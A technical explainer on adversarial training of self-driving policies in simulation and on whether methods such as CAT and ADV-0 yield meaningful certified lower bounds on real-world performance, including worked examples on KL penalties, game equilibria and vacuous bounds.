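# Certified lower bounds on the real-world performance of driving policies trained against adversaries

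## Driving policies, simulated traffic and training against an adversary

A certified lower bound on a self-driving car's performance is a number that the performance provably does not fall below if stated assumptions hold. Adversarial training prepares driving software in simulation by repeatedly putting it into traffic chosen to make it fail. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) offers a lower bound on real-world performance for one such method, ADV-0. Whether the training can support a bound depends on what it optimises and on the simulated world it uses.

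### Driving as a decision process

A driving policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network, which training adjusts until its driving scores well. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the policy chooses an action, and a transition rule $P$ gives the probability of every possible next state. A number called the reward scores the step. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

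Such a process can be small. In an early driving experiment, described in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The state was four numbers: two coordinates, speed and heading. The action was an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² and a steering angle between −20° and 20°, updated every twentieth of a second. The car received reward for speed and for staying near the centre of its target lane, and lost reward for harsh acceleration or steering. Leaving the road subtracted 5 points and ended the trip.

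The return is the total reward over a trip, with later rewards counting for less. Its expected value is

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 80 steps away counts for about 0.45 of an immediate one. The expectation averages over chance in the policy and in the world. Everything the car does not control sits inside $P$, including the other drivers. If their habits change, $P$ changes, and the same policy has a different expected return.

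For training, $P$ is a simulator, commonly loaded with recorded scenes from sources such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic logs. The simulator rebuilds the road and the vehicles' starting positions, and the policy controls one vehicle, called the "ego" vehicle. The simplest way to simulate the other vehicles is log replay, in which each repeats its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. A car-following model is slightly more lifelike because it sets each vehicle's speed by the gap to the one in front. Either way the simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the policy's action at one step changes what it observes at the next. For example, if the policy brakes late, it then observes a shorter gap. Log replay is only partly closed-loop, however, because a replayed car will not brake for an ego vehicle that has drifted into its path.

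### Why recorded traffic teaches little about danger

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At 50 km/h, a nine-second scene covers 125 metres, so even at the San Francisco rate only about one such scene in 200,000 would contain a crash. A penalty of 1,000 points for crashing would then lower the average return by only 0.005 points. As Ma and colleagues pointed out, the average can look excellent despite the failures.

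The same scarcity also impairs training, which estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, from a sample of driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, considered the case where only a fraction $\rho$ of the samples carries any information about safety. Under an independence assumption that they find reasonable early in training, a gradient estimate that averages over all samples has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of one that keeps only the informative samples. If $\rho$ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. They add that the policy needs near misses as well as crashes, because it cannot learn the right action without examples in which that action averted a crash.

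Such events are too rare to wait for on the road and too dangerous to stage there. At human levels of safety, a fatal crash occurs about once every 100 million miles, according to Liu and Feng. Adversarial training instead creates these events in simulation, without changing the learning step. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes replay, graded curricula and adversarial training as differing mainly in how they construct the distribution of training scenes.

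### The game, and one round of it

The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi,P_\psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is the adversary, a learned generator of other vehicles' behaviour, $P_\psi$ is the world where that adversary controls the surrounding traffic, and $\Psi$ is the set of adversaries that the designer permits. The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return when each policy drives in the permitted traffic that is worst for it. For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is that policy's worst-case value over the permitted worlds. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever return the policy loses.

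The effect of adversarial training depends a good deal on $\Psi$. Training against an adversary with no power is just ordinary training. If the adversary has unlimited power, it can ram the car whatever the car does, so every policy scores equally badly and none learns anything. For driving, the adversary is usually restrained by a traffic prior, a model of ordinary traffic learned from recorded driving. The adversary may make unusual choices, but they can depart only so far from what is plausible under the prior.

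*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, illustrates one round. For example, the simulator might draw a recorded nine-second scene in which a car travels in the next lane, slightly ahead. CAT uses the first second as history. A motion-prediction network, serving as the traffic prior, proposes 32 paths the car might take over the remaining eight seconds, each with a probability. CAT also looks up the last five paths the policy drove in this scene. It pairs each proposed path with each of the policy's paths and checks whether the two vehicles would overlap. A first overlap at step $k$ scores $0.99^k$, because predictions further ahead are less reliable. A proposed path's final score is its prior probability times its average collision score across the policy's paths, weighted by how likely each of those paths is.

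With four candidates, invented probabilities and equal weights on the five ego paths, the sum goes like this:

| Neighbour's path | Prior probability | Overlaps with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.749 | none of the 5 | 0 |
| Merges gently | 0.200 | 1 of 5, at step 40 | 0.027 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.050 | all 5, at step 20 | 0.041 |
| Swerves wildly across the road | 0.001 | all 5, at step 10 | 0.001 |

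The sharp cut-in wins. The wild swerve would cause a crash just as surely, but the prior makes it too improbable to choose. CAT now resets the scene and runs it with the neighbour on the cut-in path. The policy drives, probably crashes, and collects the penalty. The learning algorithm shifts the network towards braking or yielding earlier, and the path just driven joins the record for this scene. When the scene comes up again, the policy may yield in time, the sharp cut-in then scores lower, and some other path becomes the most dangerous one. (The same search without the learning step would be stress testing.)

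CAT's adversary looks for collisions, although the formula's objective is low return. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, assuming that the policy always heads for its destination and that a collision ends the episode.

### From simulated robots to simulated traffic

The scheme came from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot. A floor with the wrong friction, for example, acts like an unexpected push at the feet. They therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to apply such forces. The exact solution of this game is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but finding one takes too much computation. Pinto and colleagues instead alternated between improving the robot's policy against a frozen adversary and improving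 the adversary against a frozen policy. On four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, the resulting policies earned more reward on average than ordinary ones, even with the adversary switched off.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to the lane-changing car described above, with an adversary that could disturb acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. The strict zero-sum version had three problems. Some policies became so cautious that they drove poorly, and some failed early in training and never recovered. The adversary also tended to push at full strength constantly, which made it predictable, and policies overfitted to it. To address these problems, they added a bonus to the adversary's reward for staying below full strength, which makes the game only partly competitive.

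Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, trained policies for a roundabout in simulation and ran them, without further training, on model cars at 1:25 scale. During training, an adversary disturbed the policy's observations, its actions or both. The policies trained with disturbed actions, alone or together with disturbed observations, had no crashes in a combined 52 trials, while the policy trained with only disturbed observations had 10 crashes in 26 trials. Training against an adversary therefore did not always prevent crashes on the physical track, and the results depended heavily on what the adversary disturbed.

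CAT's adversary drove the other cars, unlike those in the two earlier driving experiments, and it started from recorded traffic. It took about three seconds per scene, compared with two to three minutes for an earlier generator, which made it practical to create new attacks throughout training. Zhang and colleagues used 500 Waymo scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing. On the test scenes, CAT reduced the crash rate from 19.9% to 13.4% in replayed traffic and from 43.3% to 28.2% in adversarial traffic, with route completion in replayed traffic almost unchanged. A cruder adversary that followed hand-written rules also reduced crashes, but a policy trained against it completed only 62% of its route in replayed traffic, compared with 73% for ordinary training.

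CAT is still a standard baseline, but later results suggest treating its numbers with some care. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a similar set of scenes and found crash rates in normal traffic of 18.7% with replay and 16.0% with CAT. This 2.7-point gap is no larger than the spread they report for replay alone. They mainly criticize existing adversaries for generating many scenes where a crash is unavoidable, such as when a car in the next lane drives straight into the ego vehicle's side. The policy receives the same penalty whatever it does in such a scene, and mostly learns to be timid. They retrained the generator to prefer scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive, and trained more often on scenes where they predicted the current policy would fail. Crash rates fell to 11.8% in normal traffic and 31.4% in adversarial traffic.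 These rates come from short simulated scenes, many of them busy, so they do not translate into crashes per kilometre, but a policy that crashes in more than one scene in ten is far from ready for deployment.

Other researchers have changed the payoffs. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) objects that an adversary with a zero-sum reward may only make the ride slow or uncomfortable, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives its adversary a limited budget of attacks and a separate reward for causing safety failures. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) replaced the pure attacker with a "teacher" that has to drive safely through its own scenes. These changes probably improve training, but they also depart from the formula's plain minimum over $\Psi$, so a good final score need not be the policy's worst-case value over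 the original set.

Self-play, in which copies of one policy make up the traffic, can also produce robust driving without a dedicated adversary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called GIGAFLOW with up to 150 road users in each world and trained a single network over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, using no recorded human driving. Because rewards differed randomly between agents, some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy beat the previous best results on three public benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged five of the collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

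A weakness of self-play is that copies of one policy can learn to rely on each other to cooperate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. The policies fell short of GIGAFLOW's results, in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moved closer to real sensors by training policies on camera-like images and, after a light adaptation of the perception component, obtained robust driving from real-world observations.

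### How far one kind of traffic is from another

To hold an adversary near the traffic prior, or to ask how far either is from the road, one needs a measure of distance between probability distributions. Two will recur. The total variation distance between distributions $A$ and $B$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event $E$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)=\max_{E}\,|A(E)-B(E)|.$$

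The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with outcomes $x$ weighted by the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_x A(x)\ln\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}.$$

With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

In a simple example with two outcomes, the neighbouring car either cuts in or does not. The prior $B$ gives a cut-in probability of 0.01, and the adversary $A$ raises it to 0.20. The total variation distance is 0.19. The KL divergence from adversary to prior is $0.20\ln(0.20/0.01)+0.80\ln(0.80/0.99)$, or about 0.43 nats. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and from prior to adversary it is about 0.18 nats. If the prior instead gives cut-ins a probability of zero, the total variation distance rises only to 0.20, but the KL divergence from adversary to prior becomes infinite, because the adversary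 produces an event that the prior rules out.

Even if the policy learns to drive safely through everything the adversary can find within some small distance of the prior, it is unclear what, if anything, this proves about its safety on real roads. Training took place in a simulator, and the prior came from recordings with hardly any crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a simulated roundabout where the distribution of distances between vehicles differs slightly from the real one, which is enough to make the estimated crash rate too low.

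## What a certified lower bound states

Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *ADV-0* that their method "maximizes a certified lower bound on real-world performance". That phrase leaves out the details that determine whether a bound is certified. An invented claim that includes them might be that, with 99% confidence, version 4.1 of a driving policy finishes at least 95% of its trips without a crash, for trips sampled at random from one city's daytime traffic in 2026, and that anyone can recompute the figure from the published trip logs. This claim specifies a quantity, a policy, a range of driving conditions, a confidence level and the evidence, and changing any of these produces a different claim.

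### The five parts

The quantity in this example is the probability of a crash-free trip, but it could also be an expected return or a collision rate. The length of driving it covers matters a lot. Suppose the bound limited the crash probability to 0.1% per nine-second scene. A half-hour drive contains 200 such scenes, so if crashes in different scenes are independent, the bound allows a crash on up to 18% of half-hour drives.

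The policy is one fixed set of network weights, but some valid bounds apply only to an average over many policies. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) proves such bounds for robots that pick a policy at random from a probability distribution. If an engineer picks one policy and installs it permanently, the bound no longer applies, because that policy may be worse than the average. Even with fixed weights, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on real hardware, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows.

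A bound may cover a single city's traffic or an ambiguity set, which is a set of possible worlds, usually those within some distance of a reference model. Adding worlds to the set can lower the worst-case value but never raise it, so a bound of 30 over a wide set may be a stronger claim than a bound of 45 over a narrow one.

A certified lower bound needs a confidence level only if it is computed from a sample. A 99% confidence level means that if 100 teams each took a fresh sample and computed a bound the same way, on average at most one would publish a false bound. It does not mean that 99% of trips go well.

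An outsider must be able to repeat the check from the evidence, without trusting the developer. For ADV-0, an outsider can read the derivation, but computing the bound also requires the trained policy, the adversary and the traffic prior, and the code is not public. The formula also includes the policy's expected return in adversarial traffic, which can only be estimated from a limited number of simulated trips, so any bound computed from it needs a confidence level too.

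### Every trip, every world, or one sampled world

The strictest guarantee involves no probabilities and covers every trajectory, meaning every course of events possible in the model. Under this guarantee, the car does not crash, wherever it starts and whatever the other vehicles do within stated limits. Researchers often seek proofs of this type for image classifiers, using a program called a verifier to prove that changing an image by less than a set amount cannot change the network's classification.

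A good benchmark score does not provide such a guarantee, because a policy that crashes in 2% of scenes still has a 13% chance of getting through 100 test scenes without a crash. Harder tests help, but they do not provide one either. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports two scores for image classifiers: the share of images where a verifier proves the answer stable, and the share where a strong attack fails to change it. The second score is always at least as high as the first, because an attack cannot change any answer proved stable and may fail to change some of the others. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) accordingly lists adversarial training as an "empirical" defence, separate from methods that compute how large a disturbance the network can withstand.

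A weaker guarantee allows bad trips but bounds the average in every world of an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$J(\pi,P)\ge b\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{U}.$$

In other words, the policy's worst-case value over the set is at least $b$. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) computed certificates of this form for supervised learning, but as upper bounds, because they measured loss instead of return. Their set contains every data distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. The Wasserstein distance is the least average amount by which the data must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other.

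Sinha and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem, and the two results are easy to confuse. The theorem shows that, for smooth losses, the gradient of the training objective shrinks towards zero on average, apart from a fixed error that comes from searching inexactly for the worst disturbance. Training therefore settles down, but the theorem doesn't limit how high the loss is when it does. The convergence theorem for ADV-0 has the same limitation. It shows that an idealised version of the training, with exact optimisation on both sides, reaches an equilibrium between policy and adversary, but the policy can still perform badly at that equilibrium. For example, if the adversary can always ram the car, the car crashes at equilibrium.

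The remaining kind of guarantee concerns only the world that supplied the sample:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ge \hat b\,\big)\ge 0.99.$$

Here $\hat b$ is a number computed from randomly chosen real trips, and the probability is over the random choice of those trips. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) gives a guarantee of this form for robots, with an upper bound as well as a lower one. The guarantee assumes that the test environments are drawn independently from one distribution and that the score has known limits, such as 0 and 1.

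A confidence interval from simulation looks the same. A million simulated trips can estimate the simulator's success rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 99% confidence. But if the rate is 95% in the simulator and 80% on the road, more simulated trips only narrow the interval around 95%. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some of the same tests in simulation and in the real world, and using the differences to adjust the simulator's average.

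Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments to guarantee that a small drone would have an average collision-free rate of at least 88.6% in new ones. In hardware tests, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least this well about 9% of the time, so the trials are fairly weak evidence that the guarantee carries over to real flight. Majumdar and colleagues also extended their method so that a guarantee can cover test environments from a different distribution than the training ones.

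### A bound on return is not a bound on safety

Suppose policy A earns 50 points on every trip. Policy B earns 55 on 95% of trips and −45 on the 5% that end in a crash, so its average is also $0.95\times55-0.05\times45=50$. A lower bound of 50 on expected return holds for both policies, even though B crashes on 5% of trips.

A bound on return does limit crashes somewhat if one knows which returns are possible. Let $M$ be the highest return on a crash-free trip, $c$ the highest return on a trip that ends in a crash, and $p$ the crash probability. The expected return is then at most $(1-p)M+pc$, so a certified return of $b$ implies

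$$p\le\frac{M-b}{M-c}.$$

With $M=55$, $c=-45$ and $b=50$, the limit on the crash rate is 5%. This equals B's crash rate, but the same limit applies to A, which never crashes. Lowering the limit to one crash in a million trips would require a certified return of 54.9999 out of a possible 55.

Reward functions used in practice can weaken the connection further. In the ADV-0 experiments, a crash deducts 10 points, the same amount the car gains for ten metres of progress along its route. A crash also ends the trip, so the car gets no further reward, but neither does a car that stops for good. A policy that brakes safely and never moves again therefore scores only 10 points more than one that crashes at the same spot. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later crashes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps per second, a crash after 30 seconds counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one.

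Nie and colleagues' results show the same gap between return and safety. Averaged over six learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 had the highest return in replayed traffic of any training method compared (49.56 points), but they still crashed in 15.9% of scenes. In a separate experiment, they tuned an adversary once, before training a policy against it. This policy earned slightly more than one trained on replayed traffic (43.14 points against 42.66) but crashed more often (37.8% of scenes against 34.4%).

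Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found problems like this throughout the field. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and reviewed those used in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Most of the functions failed the first three checks. One of these three is to calculate the crash probability at which a reward function rates a risky choice and a safe one equally, and compare it with the risk people accept. For the reward in the example of A and B, that probability is 5%, which is much higher than passengers would accept.

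A bound on safety alone does not show that a policy drives well, because a policy that never moves the car satisfies any limit on the crashes it causes. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) reports reward and certified safety separately for simulated highway driving, which seems the right practice.

### Vacuous bounds

A bound can be true but useless. Badithela and colleagues point out that the interval from 0 to 1 meets their definition of a valid guarantee, because every possible success rate lies inside it. Stating that interval requires no testing. Similarly, a lower bound on return is vacuous if it lies below the lowest possible return.

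The ADV-0 bound is vacuous at the divergence that Nie and colleagues measured. It starts from the expected return in adversarial traffic and subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence $D$ from the adversary to the traffic prior, averaged over scenes:

$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ge J(\pi,P_\psi)-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest return the reward limits allow, and no return can be lower than $-V_{\max}$. Nie and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ and report a divergence of 0.27 nats after two million training steps, so the penalty is $99\times1.414\times0.520\times V_{\max}$, or about $73V_{\max}$. Even a policy with a perfect score in adversarial traffic would get a bound of about $-72V_{\max}$, which is far below the lowest possible return. For such a policy, the bound becomes informative only when the divergence falls below about 0.0002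 nats, less than a thousandth of the reported value.

Nie and colleagues also derive a "safety certificate", an upper bound on the discounted total of safety costs. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total cannot exceed 100, but with the same $\gamma$ and divergence, the certificate's bound is more than 7,000.

A vacuous bound doesn't mean the policies are bad, and a tighter proof might extract a useful number from the same measurements. Nie and colleagues also present their bound partly as motivation for the training objective. A vacuous bound doesn't help anyone decide whether the car is fit for the road, but it can still motivate the objective, because a higher return in adversarial traffic raises the bound by the same amount if the divergence stays fixed.

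### A certificate moves the doubt to its assumptions

Every certificate states that performance is at least $b$ if certain assumptions hold. The proof shows that the bound follows from the assumptions, so the remaining doubt is about whether they hold. This is progress when the assumptions are easier to check than the performance itself. Some of the assumptions that Majumdar and colleagues make are easy to check, such as that the cost lies between 0 and 1, which is true by definition. It is harder to establish that the training environments are independent draws from the same distribution as the ones the robot will meet later. ADV-0 relies on the real world being close to its traffic prior, which Nie and colleagues call a strong assumption.

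Doubt about the assumptions can matter more than the stated confidence level. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the assumptions hold, and the bound has 99% confidence when they do, the certificate justifies about 79% confidence in the bound. Collecting enough data to raise the 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to that figure.

Suppose a developer assumes that real traffic lies within 0.1 nats of a model, and the assumption is true but nobody can check it. The resulting bound is also true, but an outsider cannot distinguish it from the same bound with a false assumption, so it fails as a certificate of real-world performance. The developer has proved a conditional statement and guessed that its premise holds. By contrast, a 99% bound that turns out to be false because of an unlucky sample was still a proper certificate, since the stated confidence allowed for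 this.

A bound on version 4.1 of the driving software stays true of that version but does not transfer to version 4.2, even if the update only fixes a known fault. If both versions would steer and accelerate identically throughout at least 99% of trips, the crash-free rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so the developer can keep a slightly weaker bound. But retraining a neural network tends to change its outputs slightly almost everywhere, so few trips would be identical, and the developer would usually have to repeat the sampling or the proof. A bound that rests on sampled traffic can also stop applying while the policy stays the same, for instance when a city changes its road layout or other manufacturers update their own cars.

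## Whether the trained adversary is the worst case

The large penalty in the ADV-0 formula makes its bound vacuous. Game theory can also give a lower bound from adversarial training, without a penalty, but only if training has reached an exact equilibrium between the policy and the adversary.

### The equilibrium argument

Suppose a car approaches a merge where a neighbouring driver will either cut in or dawdle. The policy can yield or hold its speed, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance. With invented returns, the game looks like this:

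| Policy | Neighbour cuts in | Neighbour dawdles |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 40 | 20 |
| Holds speed | 10 | 50 |

A policy that always yields might earn only 20, and one that always holds its speed might earn only 10. A policy that yields at random with probability 2/3 earns 30 on average whatever the neighbour does. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because every policy averages 30 against a neighbour that cuts in at random with probability 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 30, and these two random strategies are its equilibrium.

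The same reasoning covers any zero-sum game that has an equilibrium. Let $\pi^*$ and $\psi^*$ be the equilibrium policy and adversary, and $v^*$ the value of the game. At equilibrium the adversary cannot lower the return by changing its behaviour, so

$$J(\pi^*,P_\psi)\ge J(\pi^*,P_{\psi^*})=v^*\quad\text{for every }\psi\in\Psi.$$

If real traffic behaves like some adversary in the permitted set $\Psi$, and training has found the equilibrium, then the policy earns at least $v^*$ on the road, where $v^*$ is its return against the trained adversary.

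Training can miss the equilibrium even in this small game. In the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues, each side improves against a frozen opponent. The policy's best reply to a neighbour that cuts in is to always yield. The adversary's best reply is then to dawdle, the policy's best reply to dawdling is to hold speed, and the adversary's best reply to that is to cut in again. If each side optimises fully on its turn, the pair repeats this cycle forever. If training stops just after the policy has learned to always yield, the logged return is 40, which is twice the policy's worst-case value and more than any policy can guarantee.

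### Why the error runs the wrong way

Because the worst-case value is a minimum, any particular adversary $\hat\psi$ that training happens to find satisfies

$$J(\pi,P_{\hat\psi})\ge\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,P_\psi).$$

The return against a trained adversary is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case value, and a certificate needs a lower one. A better search brings the upper bound down, but it never turns into a lower bound unless someone also proves that no worse adversary exists. (ADV-0's own formula avoids this problem because it holds for any adversary, strong or weak. It pays for that with the penalty.)

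*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the revised ADV-0 paper, measures the error in one case. To pick an attack, ADV-0 generates 32 candidate paths for one neighbouring vehicle and uses a fast proxy to estimate the policy's return against each. Nie and colleagues ran all 32 paths in the simulator for 20 held-out scenes, at four stages of training and with five random seeds, for a total of 12,800 runs. The policy averaged 43.2 points against randomly chosen paths, 29.9 against the proxy's choices, and 27.6 against the most damaging of the 32.

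So the proxy finds strong attacks, but anyone who took 29.9 for the worst case would have overstated it by 2.3 points. The true minimum could be lower still, because 27.6 is only the lowest return among 32 sampled paths for a single vehicle. (Some of the 2.3 points may be luck. Each path had one run, and the lowest of 32 noisy scores tends to fall below that path's own average.)

A cruder attack gives some idea of how much lower the minimum might be. A policy trained on replayed traffic averaged a return of 39.13 under ADV-0's attacks, but 24.90 under a hand-written rule that bends the neighbour's path into the car's way. The rule ignores the traffic prior, so some of its paths may lie outside the permitted set. ADV-0's search therefore probably accounts for only part of the 14-point gap, and the split between the search and the prior is unknown.

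### Exploitability

The standard measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is its exploitability, the difference between the value of the game and the policy's worst-case value:

$$v^*-\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,P_\psi).$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In the merge game, the policy that always yields has an exploitability of 10.

Measuring exploitability runs into the same problem, because its formula contains the same minimum. Researchers usually freeze the policy and train a fresh adversary against it. If that adversary is weaker than the worst case, the estimated minimum is too high and the estimated exploitability too low. The value $v^*$ is usually unknown too, so researchers commonly replace it with the return of a new policy trained against the frozen adversary. That search can also fall short, which again makes the measured gap too small. A measured gap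 of zero may mean that training has reached equilibrium, or that both searches fell short.

In the ADV-0 experiments, for example, trained policies averaged 44.60 points against an adversary that resampled paths from the original traffic prior, and 43.47 against one that had also learned from its earlier attacks. The second adversary found weaknesses that lowered the average by another 1.1 points, and a third might lower it further.

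### What ADV-0's equilibrium theorem proves

Nie and colleagues base their convergence proof for an idealised ADV-0 on a value function $V$, which gives the return the policy can expect from each state $s$ onwards. Any guess at $V$ can be updated by looking one step ahead. The policy takes its best action, on the assumption that the adversary then picks the most harmful distribution of traffic $G$ but pays a charge for straying from the prior $G_{\text{ref}}$:

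$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_a\min_G\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the temperature $\tau$ is the penalty per nat of divergence. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ is a KL-regularized robust Bellman operator.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of each traffic path by $e^{-Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the return that follows from the path, and rescales the results to sum to one. This shifts probability toward damaging paths. The policy's resulting return is a "soft minimum", which lies between the worst return and the average return under the prior.

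If two guesses, $V$ and $U$, differ by at most $d$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one update. This is because the guesses enter the formula only through the discounted value of the next state, and neither the soft minimum nor the choice of the best action can widen the difference. The update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same fixed point from any starting guess. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 updates reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

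The policy at the fixed point would have a real guarantee. Let $v_\tau$ be the value of this game, with the charge included. For any adversary whose traffic diverges from the prior by a total of $D$ nats over a trip, the equilibrium inequality gives

$$J(\pi^*,P_\psi)\ge v_\tau-\tau D.$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the sampling temperature that worked best in the ADV-0 experiments, a divergence of 0.27 nats would subtract only 0.027 points, far less than the penalty in the ADV-0 formula.

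$v_\tau$ is hard to calculate. The penalty on divergence is so small that the exact adversary concentrates on the most damaging traffic that the prior allows. Choosing a family of paths with a prior probability of one in a million adds a penalty of only $0.1\times\ln(10^6)$, or about 1.4 points. So $v_\tau$ can exceed the policy's average return on any such family by at most 1.4 points, and calculating it requires finding those very rare paths.

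### How the training differs from the theorem

ADV-0's training falls short of the theorem's exact optimisation on both sides, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge in discussing several of the differences.

The adversary searches 32 sampled paths instead of all possible ones. If the generator produces some type of attack once in 1,000 samples, about 3% of batches will contain it. The generator learns from its attacks and shifts towards damaging paths, but it gets no direct feedback on a path it has never sampled.

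The proxy adds its own errors. It compares each candidate with the policy's last five recorded drives in the scene, so it doesn't account for how the policy would react to that candidate. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true returns is 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. It ranks the most damaging of the 32 candidates first 61% of the time and in the top four 84% of the time.

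In ADV-0, the neighbouring vehicle follows one chosen path for the whole scene, whereas the theorem's adversary chooses again at every step. If the car brakes early for a cut-in, ADV-0's neighbour merges ahead of it and drives on, but the theorem's neighbour could respond by braking as well. All these differences make the actual adversary weaker than the theorem's, so the measured return is too high.

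The policy is a neural network trained for a limited number of gradient steps between changes to the adversary. Some of the learning algorithms also reuse drives recorded against older versions of the adversary. The proof relies on the objective being linear in the policy's action probabilities, but the objective is not linear in the network's weights, so training can stall or cycle. A policy that stops short of equilibrium may have a worst-case value below $v^*$, in which case the equilibrium argument is also too optimistic.

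ADV-0 also leaves the KL penalty out of the policy's reward. This omission probably matters least, because the adversary commits to its path at the start of the scene, so the policy can't affect the penalty.

None of five training runs diverged over two million steps, which suggests that training is stable. But a stable return does not show that training has reached equilibrium, because the return can also be stable when the adversary has stopped finding stronger attacks, even if they exist.

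The proxy's errors hardly affect training. When Nie and colleagues replaced the proxy with exact returns from the simulator, the trained policies' average return rose only from 46.1 to 46.3, and their crash rate fell from 24.0% to 23.7%. A certificate would still need to account for the proxy's errors.

### Surviving one adversary and meeting another

If training had come close to equilibrium, a new adversary from the same set should do little extra damage. Experiments have often found otherwise.

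Ma and colleagues froze their lane-changing policies and trained a new adversary against each one. The ordinary policy started with a high return and no failures, but its return dropped quickly as the new adversary improved. Policies trained with the method of Pinto and colleagues earned about the same return as the ordinary one. Across all the tests, which included changes to the car's steering response and axle positions, most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary policy. Ma and colleagues think training had probably settled on poor equilibria.

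One policy did much better and had no failures against its new adversary. Its training combined the bonus for adversaries that stay below full strength with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In the merge game, such averaging breaks the cycle between yielding and holding speed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a test on an empty road.

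In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues found that simulated robot policies trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new ones. Training against a population of adversaries, with one drawn at random each time, gave more robust policies. A population makes it harder for a policy to overfit to one adversary, but there may still be worse adversaries than any in the population.

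Two more recent driving papers tested DARRL, which trains a policy while an adversary disturbs its observations one step at a time. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, DARRL completed 98.5% of unprotected left turns when it was not attacked. A new adversary that planned over several steps cut this to 57% when it could change each observation by up to 0.03, and to 68% when the limit was 0.05.

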